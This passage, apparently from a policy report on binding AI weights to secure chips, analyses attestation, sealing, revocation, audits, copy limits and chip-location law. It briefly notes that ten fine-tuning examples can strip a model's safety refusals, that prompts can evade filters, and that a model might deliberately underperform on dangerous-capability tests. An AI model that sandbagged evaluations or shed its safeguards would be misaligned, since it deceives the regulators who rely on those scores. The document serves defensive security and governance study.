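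Bajic's launch post gives no chip count. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026), based on interviews with the company, offers a guess of about 35 cards. A Taalas vice president told the same outlet that even models with trillions of weights would need a "few tens of chips". At 20 billion weights per chip, a model with one trillion weights would need 50 chips, which roughly fits that claim, but one with five trillion would need 250.

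### From one chip to a closed group

For a model this size, "the chip" has to mean a closed group, a fixed list of chips that share weights and intermediate results only with one another. The links between them then need protection too.

The Next Platform reports that Taalas fits ten HC1 cards into an ordinary server and plans to spread larger models across cards over PCIe. Each card would run some of the layers and pass its results to the next. If the links were unencrypted, the host computer could read those results. It could also use the (1, 0, 0, …) trick to read out weights from the first layer on each card, so a model spread over 125 cards would give it 125 layers to try.

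Encrypting the links between chips is easy in principle, but it has to be fast. At 12,000 tokens per second, each token has 83 microseconds to pass through 30 chips, or 2.8 microseconds per chip. Asad and Grunseid found that a small write from one B200 to another typically took 14.5 microseconds with encryption and 3.7 without. Thirty encrypted transfers would take 435 microseconds and cut the rate to about 2,300 tokens per second. Dedicated circuits could be much faster. Petrie and Aarne explain that with AES-GCM, a common cipher, a chip can do most of the computation before the data arrives, so encryption adds almost no delay. The check for tampering finishes slightly later, so the chips would have to withhold their answer until then.

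With GPUs, the difficulty starts when a model spans several servers. Confidential mode on the B200 stops a GPU from exchanging data directly with the network card, so data sent between servers must pass through the CPUs at both ends, over a much slower encrypted path. A newer standard, TDISP, would bring the network card inside the protected boundary, but Asad and Grunseid write that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their system in June 2026.

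The group also needs a way to check who belongs to it. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, someone first declares, by identifier, which chips will send data to which. The chips then get one another's public keys from a central service or a locally stored table. A central service lets the owner veto any new group, but the chips must be able to reach it. The table works offline, but someone has to keep it accurate. Any network switch that does calculations on the data must also join the group, because it needs the plaintext.

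### Replacing a chip that fails

Suppose that 2 per cent of chips fail each year. A group of three GPUs then has a 6 per cent chance of losing at least one in a year, and a group of 125 hardwired chips has a 92 per cent chance. A spare GPU can take over any part of the model, but a hardwired spare can replace only a chip that holds the same part of the model, so a full set of spares would bring the total to 250 chips.

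Petrie and Aarne note that spare chips are easier to use when all the chips connect through a central hub, as in NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, than in a grid like the one Google uses for its AI chips, where one dead chip disrupts the routes around it.

When a chip leaves, the others have to delete its public key and choose new session keys. Otherwise someone could remove a working chip, report it as broken and use it to decrypt the group's later traffic. The owner must also approve the replacement, or the operator could add a chip it had tampered with. Secure messaging apps already change their keys when a member leaves a group, but the method still needs development for AI chips.

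Distinguishing a fault from a theft requires human investigation as well as technical protocols. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator send a frequent "all OK" signal and that someone investigate whenever the signal stops. At the same 2 per cent failure rate, an operator with 100,000 chips would have to investigate five or six of them every day.

Confidential mode also makes faults harder to diagnose, because it disables the GPU's detailed profiling tools to prevent leaks. Asad and Grunseid once measured a 16 per cent slowdown on a workload whose true slowdown is 2 per cent, because an earlier test had left the GPU in a bad state. They now restart the machine between tests. A technician at the bank could do the same, but the machine would have to pass attestation again and reload the weights after each restart.

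### Who makes the keys

Provisioning supplies a chip with the keys and weights it needs before it can start work. It involves several parties, and each key can fail in a different way.

| Key | Who usually generates it | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip's identity key | Manufacturer | Forge attestation reports |
| Weight key | Model owner | Decrypt any stored copy of the encrypted weights |
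| Storage key | The chip itself | Decrypt the data that this chip has saved |
| Firmware-signing key | Manufacturer or software maker | Issue firmware that leaks the weights |
| Licence-signing key | Model owner | Keep a chip running after the owner has withdrawn access |

The storage key is the one that can tie a file to a single chip. The chip computes it from a secret s that never leaves the hardware and the measurement M of its current software:

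k = KDF(s, M)

KDF is a key derivation function, which turns these inputs into a key. After the owner has released the weights once, the chip can encrypt them again with k and save them to an ordinary disk. Engineers call this sealing. If the bank copies the file to another server, that server's chip has a different s and cannot decrypt it. Several CPU TEEs can already derive such keys. For a model on GPUs, however, the CPU would still decrypt the file and pass the weights to the GPUs, so a way to bind the weights to the GPU itself still has to be developed.

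### Counting the copies from training

Sealing a file leaves any earlier unsealed copies unprotected. Training software regularly saves the model's progress so that a crash does not waste weeks of work. A run that saves every six hours for 90 days produces 360 copies, and the later ones may be nearly as good as the finished model. The owner could encrypt each copy with its own key and then keep track of 360 small keys instead of 360 huge files. This helps only if the unencrypted weights never leave protected hardware during training.

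Training inside a closed group from the start would achieve that, but the technology is not ready for the largest models. The biggest model in Asad and Grunseid's training tests had about 43 billion weights and ran on eight GPUs. Training across many servers would face the same block on direct network transfers. Protection also made each training step for a 41-billion-weight model 24 per cent longer with 8-bit arithmetic, which many developers use to save time, compared with 13 per cent longer with 16-bit arithmetic.

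The chips could also log what they do with the weights. Petrie and Aarne estimate that recording every operation would take about 10 kilobytes per second for each accelerator. For 100,000 accelerators that is a gigabyte per second, or 7.8 petabytes over 90 days, so they expect the chips to share the work of analysing it. Such a log could be good evidence that no plaintext left the group. But a model already trained on ordinary GPUs has no such log, and no known method can reconstruct where its copies went.

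### Updating firmware without losing the model

A firmware update changes the measurement M. The verifier will reject the chip until the new value is on its approved list. The chip also can no longer compute the old storage key, so it cannot decrypt its stored weights.

Most simply, the owner can release the weight key again after each update, but this requires a working connection to the key server. Alternatively, the chip can derive its storage key from the identity of whoever signed the firmware instead of from M. The weights then survive updates, but anyone who controls the signing key can write firmware that decrypts them. In a more careful design, the old firmware checks the new version and encrypts the storage key for it before restarting. All three methods work on existing processors, and the choice depends mainly on whom the owner trusts.

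Petrie and Aarne propose that no single party should be able to approve an update. The chip would hash the new firmware, count the valid signatures from different approved parties, and install the firmware only if the count reached a set number. Minor changes could need fewer signatures than major ones. But if any two of the owner, the chip maker and the hospital could approve an update, the maker and the hospital could install one that leaked the model's weights. To prevent this, the owner's signature would have to be compulsory, even though the owner could then block a fix that the hospital wanted.

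Someone could also secretly sign a malicious version and use it against only one victim. A signature proves that a party approved an update, but Petrie and Aarne think that proving a party never signed one would probably require evidence from every device that holds its private key. Chips could instead accept only updates that appear in a public log. Web browsers already use such logs to catch false certificates, so this would mostly require developing an existing technique.

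To stop an operator from reinstalling a flawed old version, a chip can store the lowest version number it will accept and raise it after each update, as many devices do. This protection depends on the root of trust, so Shen and Qin's attack defeats it on AMD's Milan chips. A closed group is also vulnerable during the changeover, because updated chips must keep working with those still waiting unless the whole service stops. An operator who delays one chip's update therefore keeps the old flaw available. The group needs a deadline after which it excludes any chip with the old version.

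### A backup is another copy

If the only usable weights are in one sealed module and it breaks, the model is lost. Few owners would take that risk with a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train. Backing up the module's encrypted file does not help, because the only key that opens it was in the module.

A second module holding the same weights solves the problem at the price of exclusivity. The owner could instead keep an encrypted copy and divide its key D among several custodians. In a standard method for five custodians, any three of whom can recover the key, the owner picks two random numbers, a and b, and computes:

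f(x) = D + ax + bx²

The first custodian gets f(1), the second f(2), and so on, with all arithmetic done on remainders after division by a large prime. Three points determine the curve and therefore D, while two points leave every possible value of D equally likely. Banks already protect important keys in similar ways.

The custodians should send their shares only to a replacement module that has passed attestation, and that module would then reassemble the key internally. If they reassembled the key on a laptop, they could copy it as many times as they liked. Either way, the guarantee becomes weaker than strict exclusivity, because another usable copy can exist, though only if three particular people agree to create it. That is probably the best an owner can do, since any working backup is a way to obtain a second copy.

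### Rollback and cloning

An operator can also misuse saved data in a rollback attack. Suppose a hospital pays for a million answers, and its module keeps a running count in an encrypted file on disk. The hospital copies the file when the count is at 10, uses up the rest of the allowance and puts the old file back. The module decrypts it without error because the file is genuine and came from the right device. The same attack could bring back a withdrawn adapter or an old membership list that includes a removed chip. A device that returned to an old counter could also encrypt new data with a starting number it had already used. Petrie and Aarne warn that AES-GCM must never use the same starting number twice with one key, because attackers may then be able to work out the key.

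Encryption cannot stop rollback, because the old file is authentic. The device needs state continuity, which means that after a restart it continues only from its most recent state. It can keep a hash of that state in a small permanent memory inside the chip and follow a fixed order:

1. Write the new state to disk and keep the old one.
2. Replace the hash inside the chip in a single step.
3. Release the answer.

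If the power fails before step 2, the old state still matches the hash and nobody has received an answer. If it fails after step 2, only the new state matches. Each state includes a count, so no two states are the same.

Permanent memory wears out with repeated writes. If one location survived 100,000 writes and the module wrote to it once per answer, at 100 answers per second, the location would fail in about 17 minutes. The module can avoid this by marking answers as used in blocks of 10,000. A million answers then need only 100 writes, and a power cut wastes at most 10,000 answers.

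This method is well understood for devices with their own permanent memory, which a secure weight module could have. Some current TEEs have none, so they need a separate server to store the latest state. Members of a closed group could also store it for one another, so an attacker would have to roll back most of them at once. This approach would need further development for AI hardware, particularly to handle a power cut that affects the whole group.

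In a cloning attack, the operator starts a second copy of a running service from the same saved state. Sealing prevents this across different chips, but an owner may want the service to move to another server if its own fails. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) lists single-instance enforcement, which allows only one copy to run at a time, among the hardware measures against covert large-scale deployment.

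A key server could enforce this with leases. Suppose a machine must renew its lease every hour and stops responding. The key server cannot distinguish a failed machine from a disconnected one, so it must wait for the lease to run out before starting a replacement. If the machine's clock might be 1 per cent slow, the wait is about 61 minutes. A shorter lease reduces downtime but makes the service more sensitive to network trouble. If the operator can stop the clock, no wait is long enough, so the hardware needs a clock that the host cannot control.

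### Taking access away

An owner may want to stop a chip because someone has stolen it, a customer has broken the contract, or researchers have found a dangerous flaw in the model. Stopping a chip is difficult when it is already running and has no network connection.

| Method | Connected chip | Offline chip | When the network fails | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse further key releases | Runs until it restarts | Runs until it restarts | Restarted chips cannot load the model | Works today |
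| Send a signed command to erase the key | Stops when the command arrives | Keeps running | The command does not arrive | Known method, but the operator can block it |
| Issue licences that expire | Stops at expiry | Stops at expiry | Runs until expiry | Needs a trusted clock in the hardware |
| Grant a fixed allowance of answers | Stops when the allowance runs out | Stops when the allowance runs out | No effect until the allowance runs out | Needs protection against rollback |

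A chip with sealed storage can reload its weights without approval, so the owner cannot stop it from using them by refusing further releases. An owner that wants both sealing and control therefore needs an expiring licence or an allowance.

Petrie and Aarne describe licences that also work offline. Each includes an expiry date and the lowest firmware version the chip may use, and it can arrive by any route, including a one-way link into an isolated network. The chip could measure time by counting its own operating cycles instead of using a clock, but an operator could then save licensed time for later by leaving the chip idle. They suggest usage reports as a partial remedy.

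The length of the licence is a compromise between keeping the service running through network failures and letting the owner shut it down quickly. If a hospital has a seven-day licence that it renews every day, its service will survive a network failure of at least six days, but the owner may need up to seven days to shut it down. With a one-hour licence, the owner could stop the service within an hour, but so could an attacker who cut the hospital's connection. Better engineering will not remove this conflict, because the chip cannot detect whether a hospital's cable has broken or a thief has unplugged it. The owner and the customer therefore have to agree on a length in advance.

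### Proving that the weights are gone

When the hospital retires its machine, the weights in the GPU's memory disappear soon after the power goes off. Destroying every copy of the key makes the encrypted file on disk useless, and storage drives already erase data this way.

Convincing someone else that the key is gone is harder. The chip could sign a statement that it has erased the weight key, along with a measurement of its firmware and a fresh challenge from the verifier. This shows that approved firmware ran the erasure routine, provided nobody has stolen the signing key. It doesn't rule out copies of the weight key held by the key server, the custodians or someone who extracted it earlier.

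A verifier can also test whether a device has overwritten its memory. It sends enough random data to fill the memory, then asks for a hash of all that data combined with a new random number. A device that kept the old weights would not have room for the new data. At 10 gigabytes per second, filling a B200's memory would take less than 20 seconds. But the host computer could save the random data and answer on the GPU's behalf, so the chip itself must sign the reply.

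The test is also much better at finding weights than keys, because an overlooked part of a chip could hold a 32-byte key but not 500 gigabytes of weights. According to Asad and Grunseid, the driver reserves 700 megabytes of a B200's memory in confidential mode. If the test missed that area, more than 20 million keys could be hidden there. Applying the method to AI chips would therefore require a complete inventory of their memory, which probably only the manufacturer could provide.

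Hardwired chips have no key to erase, so someone has to destroy them physically while a witness checks them against a list. Spreading the model over many chips limits the damage if one goes missing. If there are 125 chips, each contains 0.8 per cent of the weights, and RAND thought that even 1 per cent probably would not give a thief dangerous capabilities. A thief would need 32 different chips to get a quarter of the model. If a model runs on only three GPUs, each holds about a third of the weights while it is running.

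Each of these methods covers only a particular device. For copies anywhere else, the verifier still has to rely on the owner's word.

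## Which privacy and security policies could the guarantee support?

Attestation gives a verifier evidence about one machine, so it works best for policies that concern one machine. For example, a hospital that wants to keep its prompts private needs to know what the server receiving them is running. A treaty inspector verifying that a model exists in only one place would need to know whether any other computer in the world has a copy. Most proposed policies fall between these two.

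### A laboratory guarding its own weights

An AI company could require that plaintext weights exist only inside attested hardware. Its key server, acting as the verifier, would release the decryption key only to machines running approved software, and confinement would prevent administrators from accessing the weights. This would guard against the company's own staff and employees of any cloud provider it rents from. It would not protect copies left over from training or guard against the few employees who can change the key server's policy.

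Gekker and colleagues ranked AI security priorities by importance, drawing on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. Confidential computing came fourth and a secure weight module eighth. Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), a security company that sells services to AI companies, helped design the study, but independent reviewers checked the recommendations for bias.

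Anthropic's public commitments are more general. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists preventing the theft of its models as a goal. According to its *Voluntary commitments*, a framework the company published in December 2025 covers how it protects weights. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for legislation, counts unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident". But a goal of preventing theft does not commit a company to particular hardware, and outsiders cannot easily check the company's progress. If the company shared attestation reports with an auditor, outsiders would have some evidence, but only about the machines in the reports.

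### Keeping prompts from the operator

Here the verifier is the user, or an app acting for the user. Attestation shows which software will handle a prompt, and the TEE stops the operator from reading the prompt while the model processes it. If the software then deletes everything, no records remain for an employee to browse or a court to demand. A court could order the operator to install software that keeps records, but that software would have a different measurement, and an app that accepted only the old measurement would refuse to connect.

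Few patients will read source code, so they depend on the operator to publish it and on researchers to check what the approved software does.

Today's hardware is better suited to protecting users' prompts than to protecting weights. Someone who breaks into a server can read the prompts it handles during the breach, but not earlier ones if the server doesn't store them. Stolen weights stay in the attacker's hands permanently. Users who want privacy also have no reason to care how many other copies of the model exist.

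### A closed model in another country's data centre

Many governments would like AI to run within their borders, where their law protects citizens' data, but few can build advanced models. Gomes cites research from 2024 that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which had GPUs available. Governments elsewhere usually choose between running a limited model on local servers and sending data to a foreign provider. With chip-bound weights, a foreign company could instead run its closed model in the government's data centre.

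Suppose a health ministry buys such a service for its hospitals. The contract lists the identifiers of the approved servers and the measurements of the approved software. It lets the ministry's engineers inspect the source code and rebuild the program to check that it sends no patient data abroad. It also gives the model's owner control of the key server and sets how long a licence lasts without renewal. The US government may also have to agree. Since November 2026, US rules have required a licence to export advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

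The owner records each server's identifiers before shipping. Once the ministry has installed the servers, they pass attestation, receive the key and decrypt the weights inside their TEEs. Both sides verify the attestation, so the owner has evidence that approved software holds its weights, and the ministry has evidence that the same software handles its patients' records. The system works without problems for a year.

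Then the country's intelligence service asks the data centre for unsupervised access to one server. The service's engineers fit a memory interposer like DDRop and use it to pass off an altered virtual machine as the approved software. The request for the key comes from an approved server, so the key server releases it, and the intelligence service soon has a plaintext copy of the weights.

The owner sees one more key release than usual, which could be a restart after a fault. If it becomes suspicious, it can refuse to renew the licence, but then the hospitals lose access and the intelligence service keeps its copy. The owner could sue, but it would have little evidence and might have to bring the case in the ministry's own country. A secure weight module would make the theft much harder.

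The ministry also takes a risk, because the owner may have to stop renewing licences if its government imposes sanctions. With a seven-day licence, the hospitals would have at most a week to find a replacement, so a sensible ministry would keep a downloadable model ready.

With today's hardware, such a deal makes sense between countries that already trust each other, or for a model whose theft the owner could tolerate. An older model might qualify, since a thief gains less from it once better models are available.

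### Keeping safeguards attached to a model

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and often add filters that check prompts and answers. An owner or regulator can use attestation to verify that the running software includes the filters. Confinement stops the operator from moving the weights to other hardware, where it could run the model without the filters and train away the refusals.

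That training can be very cheap. Gomes cites a 2024 study in which Qi and colleagues undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. The attack worked on the downloadable Llama 2 and on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers train further. Sealing the weights therefore protects the refusals only if the owner also controls this kind of customisation, for instance by having the chip accept only adapters the owner has tested and signed. Cleverly worded prompts may still get past both the refusals and the filters.

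European law has a similar gap. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant. Gomes points out that removing refusals takes too little computing to reach that threshold.

### Testing a model without seeing it

A regulator may need to test a model whose owner will not hand over the weights, with questions that the owner should not see in advance. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype in which both sides load their secrets into a TEE:

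1. The TEE starts from published software, creates a pair of keys and attests to the public one.
2. The owner sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test program and questions.
3. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, so that malicious code in the test or the model cannot interfere with the rest of the system. Only an overall score comes out.
4. The TEE signs a statement that links the score to hashes of the model, the test program and the questions, and publishes it in a public log.
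5. When a user later sends a prompt, a TEE checks that it has loaded the same model. It signs a statement linking the prompt and the answer to the model and its score.

Both the regulator and the user can act as verifiers. If an audited model gives a harmful answer, the user can prove to the regulator which model produced it.

The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, using 500 prompts for each of three tests.

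| | In the TEE | Same number of CPU cores, no TEE | GPU, no TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of each weight | 4 bits | 4 bits | 16 bits |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The TEE had little effect on the scores, since the same 4-bit model did about as well without it. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap between the CPU and GPU results to differences in precision and context size. They report that the TEE costs 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but that figure matches the ratio for the CPU without a TEE. By their own prices, the TEE cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. A test of a million tokens would cost $58 but take more than six days.

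The paper predicts that GPUs with confidential computing will reduce the overhead to about five times. It could fall much further, since Asad and Grunseid measured losses of only a few per cent on B200s. The paper also says the lack of multi-GPU support limits model size, but Intel now lists multi-GPU attestation for the H100 and the B200.

Some problems would remain even with better hardware. A model might recognise the test and deliberately do badly on questions about dangerous skills, and the TEE would sign the misleading score. The design also allows an owner to have a compressed model audited and then deploy the full one. The attestation proves that the compressed model came from the full one, but the two may behave differently. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that users might still extract part of the model through their prompts.

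Repeating the audit on several makers' hardware would let each party choose which maker to trust, but it would also increase the risk of a leak, since a flaw in any one TEE could expose the model or the questions.

### Counting copies

A government might want to limit how many copies of a powerful model are running, with a licensing authority as the verifier. Each copy would attest under its own identifier, and confinement would prevent anyone from duplicating it. Gomes proposes such a rule for models trained with more than a set amount of computing, chosen to cover roughly today's most advanced models.

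Gomes cites two research systems as part of the technical basis. TALOS gives each running program a single identifier and blocks attempts to clone it. Keyfort provides trusted time, protection against rollback and secure moves between machines, and adds about 750 lines of trusted code. It can move a program in 0.7 seconds, but only if the program's state is at most 16 kilobytes. A 500-gigabyte model is about 30 million times that size, although most of it is fixed weights that an operator could copy in encrypted form beforehand.

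A register of attested copies can show that at least 40 copies of a model are running, but it can't rule out others, as an authority enforcing a limit of 40 would need to do. The register would help to hold a cooperative company to its licence terms. To catch a company that hides copies, the authority would need inspections, whistleblowers or other evidence from outside the chip.

### Checking an international agreement

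Rival governments might agree not to train models above a certain size, or to run a dangerous model only in specified places. The verifier would be the other government or an international inspectorate. Attestation could show what declared chips had done, and confinement could let a country prove this without revealing its weights, but neither would reveal undeclared chips.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assesses how close 20 mechanisms are to use.

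| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Physical inspection, export controls, cloud companies refusing customers |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Attestation based on commercial TEEs, location checks in software, a register of chips |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | Attestation that can withstand a state, counting a chip's computations, FlexHEG, hardware off-switches |
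| Speculative | An idea with no clear way to build it | Training runs that start only when several parties sign |

The mechanisms a treaty would need most are among the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for developing on-chip mechanisms, and another four years for them to become widespread. Counting from the paper's publication in April 2026, they would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips, in which case governments could no longer rely on a few manufacturers to build the mechanisms in.

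Some of the ratings may be slightly pessimistic. Ansari considers TEEs unready to verify large training runs partly because they could not cover several GPUs at once. NVIDIA's newer systems can, and in June, at the CC Summit (2026), the company described attestation for a whole Vera Rubin rack. But the physical attacks on TEEs still have no patch, and a treaty would have to assume that a government might use such attacks on its own machines.

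Ansari argues that treaty hardware does not have to be tamper-proof. Even a state would find it uneconomic to open thousands of chips one by one, so it may be enough that tampering leaves traces for inspectors to find. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, similarly relies on seals and inspections. This standard suits a limit on training but is too weak for confinement, because detecting tampering afterwards would not recover stolen weights.

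Gomes also takes the IAEA as a model. Chips would log their computing automatically, and inspectors would look more closely after unusual activity, a missing report or a credible tip. Penalties would begin with closer monitoring and end with referral to an international enforcement body. Gomes acknowledges that this body would depend on member states to impose any sanctions.

### Knowing where a chip is

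The Chip Security Act, the US proposal closest to becoming law, concerns where an exported chip is, not which model it runs or whether anyone has copied the weights.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a common method. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. Nothing travels faster than light, so the time t until the reply arrives puts a limit on the distance d:

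d ≤ 300,000 km per second × t ÷ 2

If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives the chip's reply within 8 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,200 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but someone would have to extract the chip's key and answer from nearby to make it seem closer. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million over several years.

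The Chip Security Act has become more flexible over time. The US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. In March 2026, the House foreign affairs committee passed a lighter version by 42 votes to 0, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). In June, the bill's House sponsor, Huizenga, offered *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which allows a year and accepts several methods, including on-site audits, location signals and periodic "attestations". These attestations are statements by a trusted company that all the chips are accounted for, and the chips do not sign them.

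By 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to put the Act into the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the bill.

On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the US would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. According to NVIDIA, the software checks the integrity of each GPU's configuration daily or on demand. It can attest Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not the older Hopper generation. Martin reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that NVIDIA has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule.

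A GPU could pass all these checks while running a stolen model. To bind a model to a chip, the owner needs a key that only that chip can use, and such a key works in any country. The owner could combine chip binding with location checks by releasing weights only to a listed chip that replies from an approved place. The server in the health ministry's data centre would still have passed both tests during the theft, because it never moved.

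The security effects of location checks are disputed. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that adding these checks could make chips less secure. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill explicitly forbids back doors and kill switches. The June text is weaker than an explicit ban. It does not direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch or anything that meaningfully undermines a chip's cybersecurity, but it leaves the department's other enforcement powers intact.

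### The argument of *The Open-Weight Paradox*

The policies above mostly assume that an owner wants to keep its weights secret. Gomes argues that governments should let weights circulate and put the safeguards in the chips that run them.

Gomes's argument starts with the shortage of computing power. China and the US together have nearly as many cloud regions with GPUs (49) as the rest of the world (52). Most countries cannot train advanced models, so downloading one is among their few ways to gain some independence. If richer countries restrict downloads and offer no supervised alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to smuggled chips, less regulated providers and unapproved tools, where oversight is weakest. The restrictions would also not cover closed models that customers can train further. Gomes therefore wants chips to log large training runs and check in regularly with an authority,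 besides the rule against duplicating the most capable models.

The evidence that restrictions lead people to hide what they do is indirect. Gomes cites a US case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA GPUs, and a Gartner survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using banned AI tools. The case involved limits on chips and the survey involved workplace rules about public AI services, so neither measures what happens when a government restricts downloadable weights.

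The proposal also conflicts with its own definition of openness. Gomes defines open weights as ones that others can download, run and adapt without depending on a central provider. A model that runs only as a registered copy on an approved chip does not meet that definition, because its users would still need someone's permission even if it were widely available.

Hardware controls also cannot contain weights that are already public. By 2025, Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, many of which people can run on ordinary computers. The safeguards Gomes lists include a limit on how much computing a chip will do for unattested work. That could slow down a public model on new chips, but it would also affect people who had downloaded the model legally, and it would not apply to older chips.

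Gomes accepts that older chips will remain in use for years, and compares the transition to the phasing out of ozone-destroying chemicals, in which new products had to meet stricter standards first. The comparison works for training the largest models, which needs large numbers of recent chips. It is less convincing for misuse of a finished model, because a criminal group may need only one cluster of old GPUs, whereas each old refrigerator scrapped reduced the ozone damage a little.

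### Who would control the chips

Governments that import chips have reason to worry about who controls those chips. Ansari warns that remote enforcement would concentrate power in the few states that produce advanced chips, above all the US. Gomes suggests regional attestation authorities under bodies such as the African Union, ASEAN or Mercosur, so that richer countries do not do all the checking. A regional authority could write its own policy and run its own verifier, but it would still have to trust the companies that supply the root keys, such as NVIDIA, Intel and AMD.

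Sealed systems would also be harder for outsiders to inspect. Independent researchers can examine downloaded weights directly, while an attested audit shows them only what the agreed test measures. Gomes wants open standards for verification but would let manufacturers keep their designs proprietary. Anyone could then read a chip's report, but outsiders could not fully examine the processor that produced it.

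The most serious political objection is that a government could use a central off-switch for models against a rival country, a competitor of a favoured company or researchers it dislikes. Gomes cites the researcher Lennart Heim's warning that a remote off-switch could deter even allied countries from using such chips. As safeguards, Gomes proposes requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, recording every action in tamper-evident logs, letting the rules expire unless governments renew them, and allowing civil society groups to challenge decisions. A chip that missed a check-in would lose some capabilities instead of stopping immediately.

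These safeguards may take longer to develop than the switch itself. Ansari rates remote-disablement technology as requiring R&D, but rates multiparty control of training runs, which uses a similar system of joint approval, as speculative. Cryptography can already require several signatures, but governments would still have to agree on who signs and what happens when a signer does not respond. Until they agree, whoever issues the licences could turn off a hospital's model without anyone else's approval.
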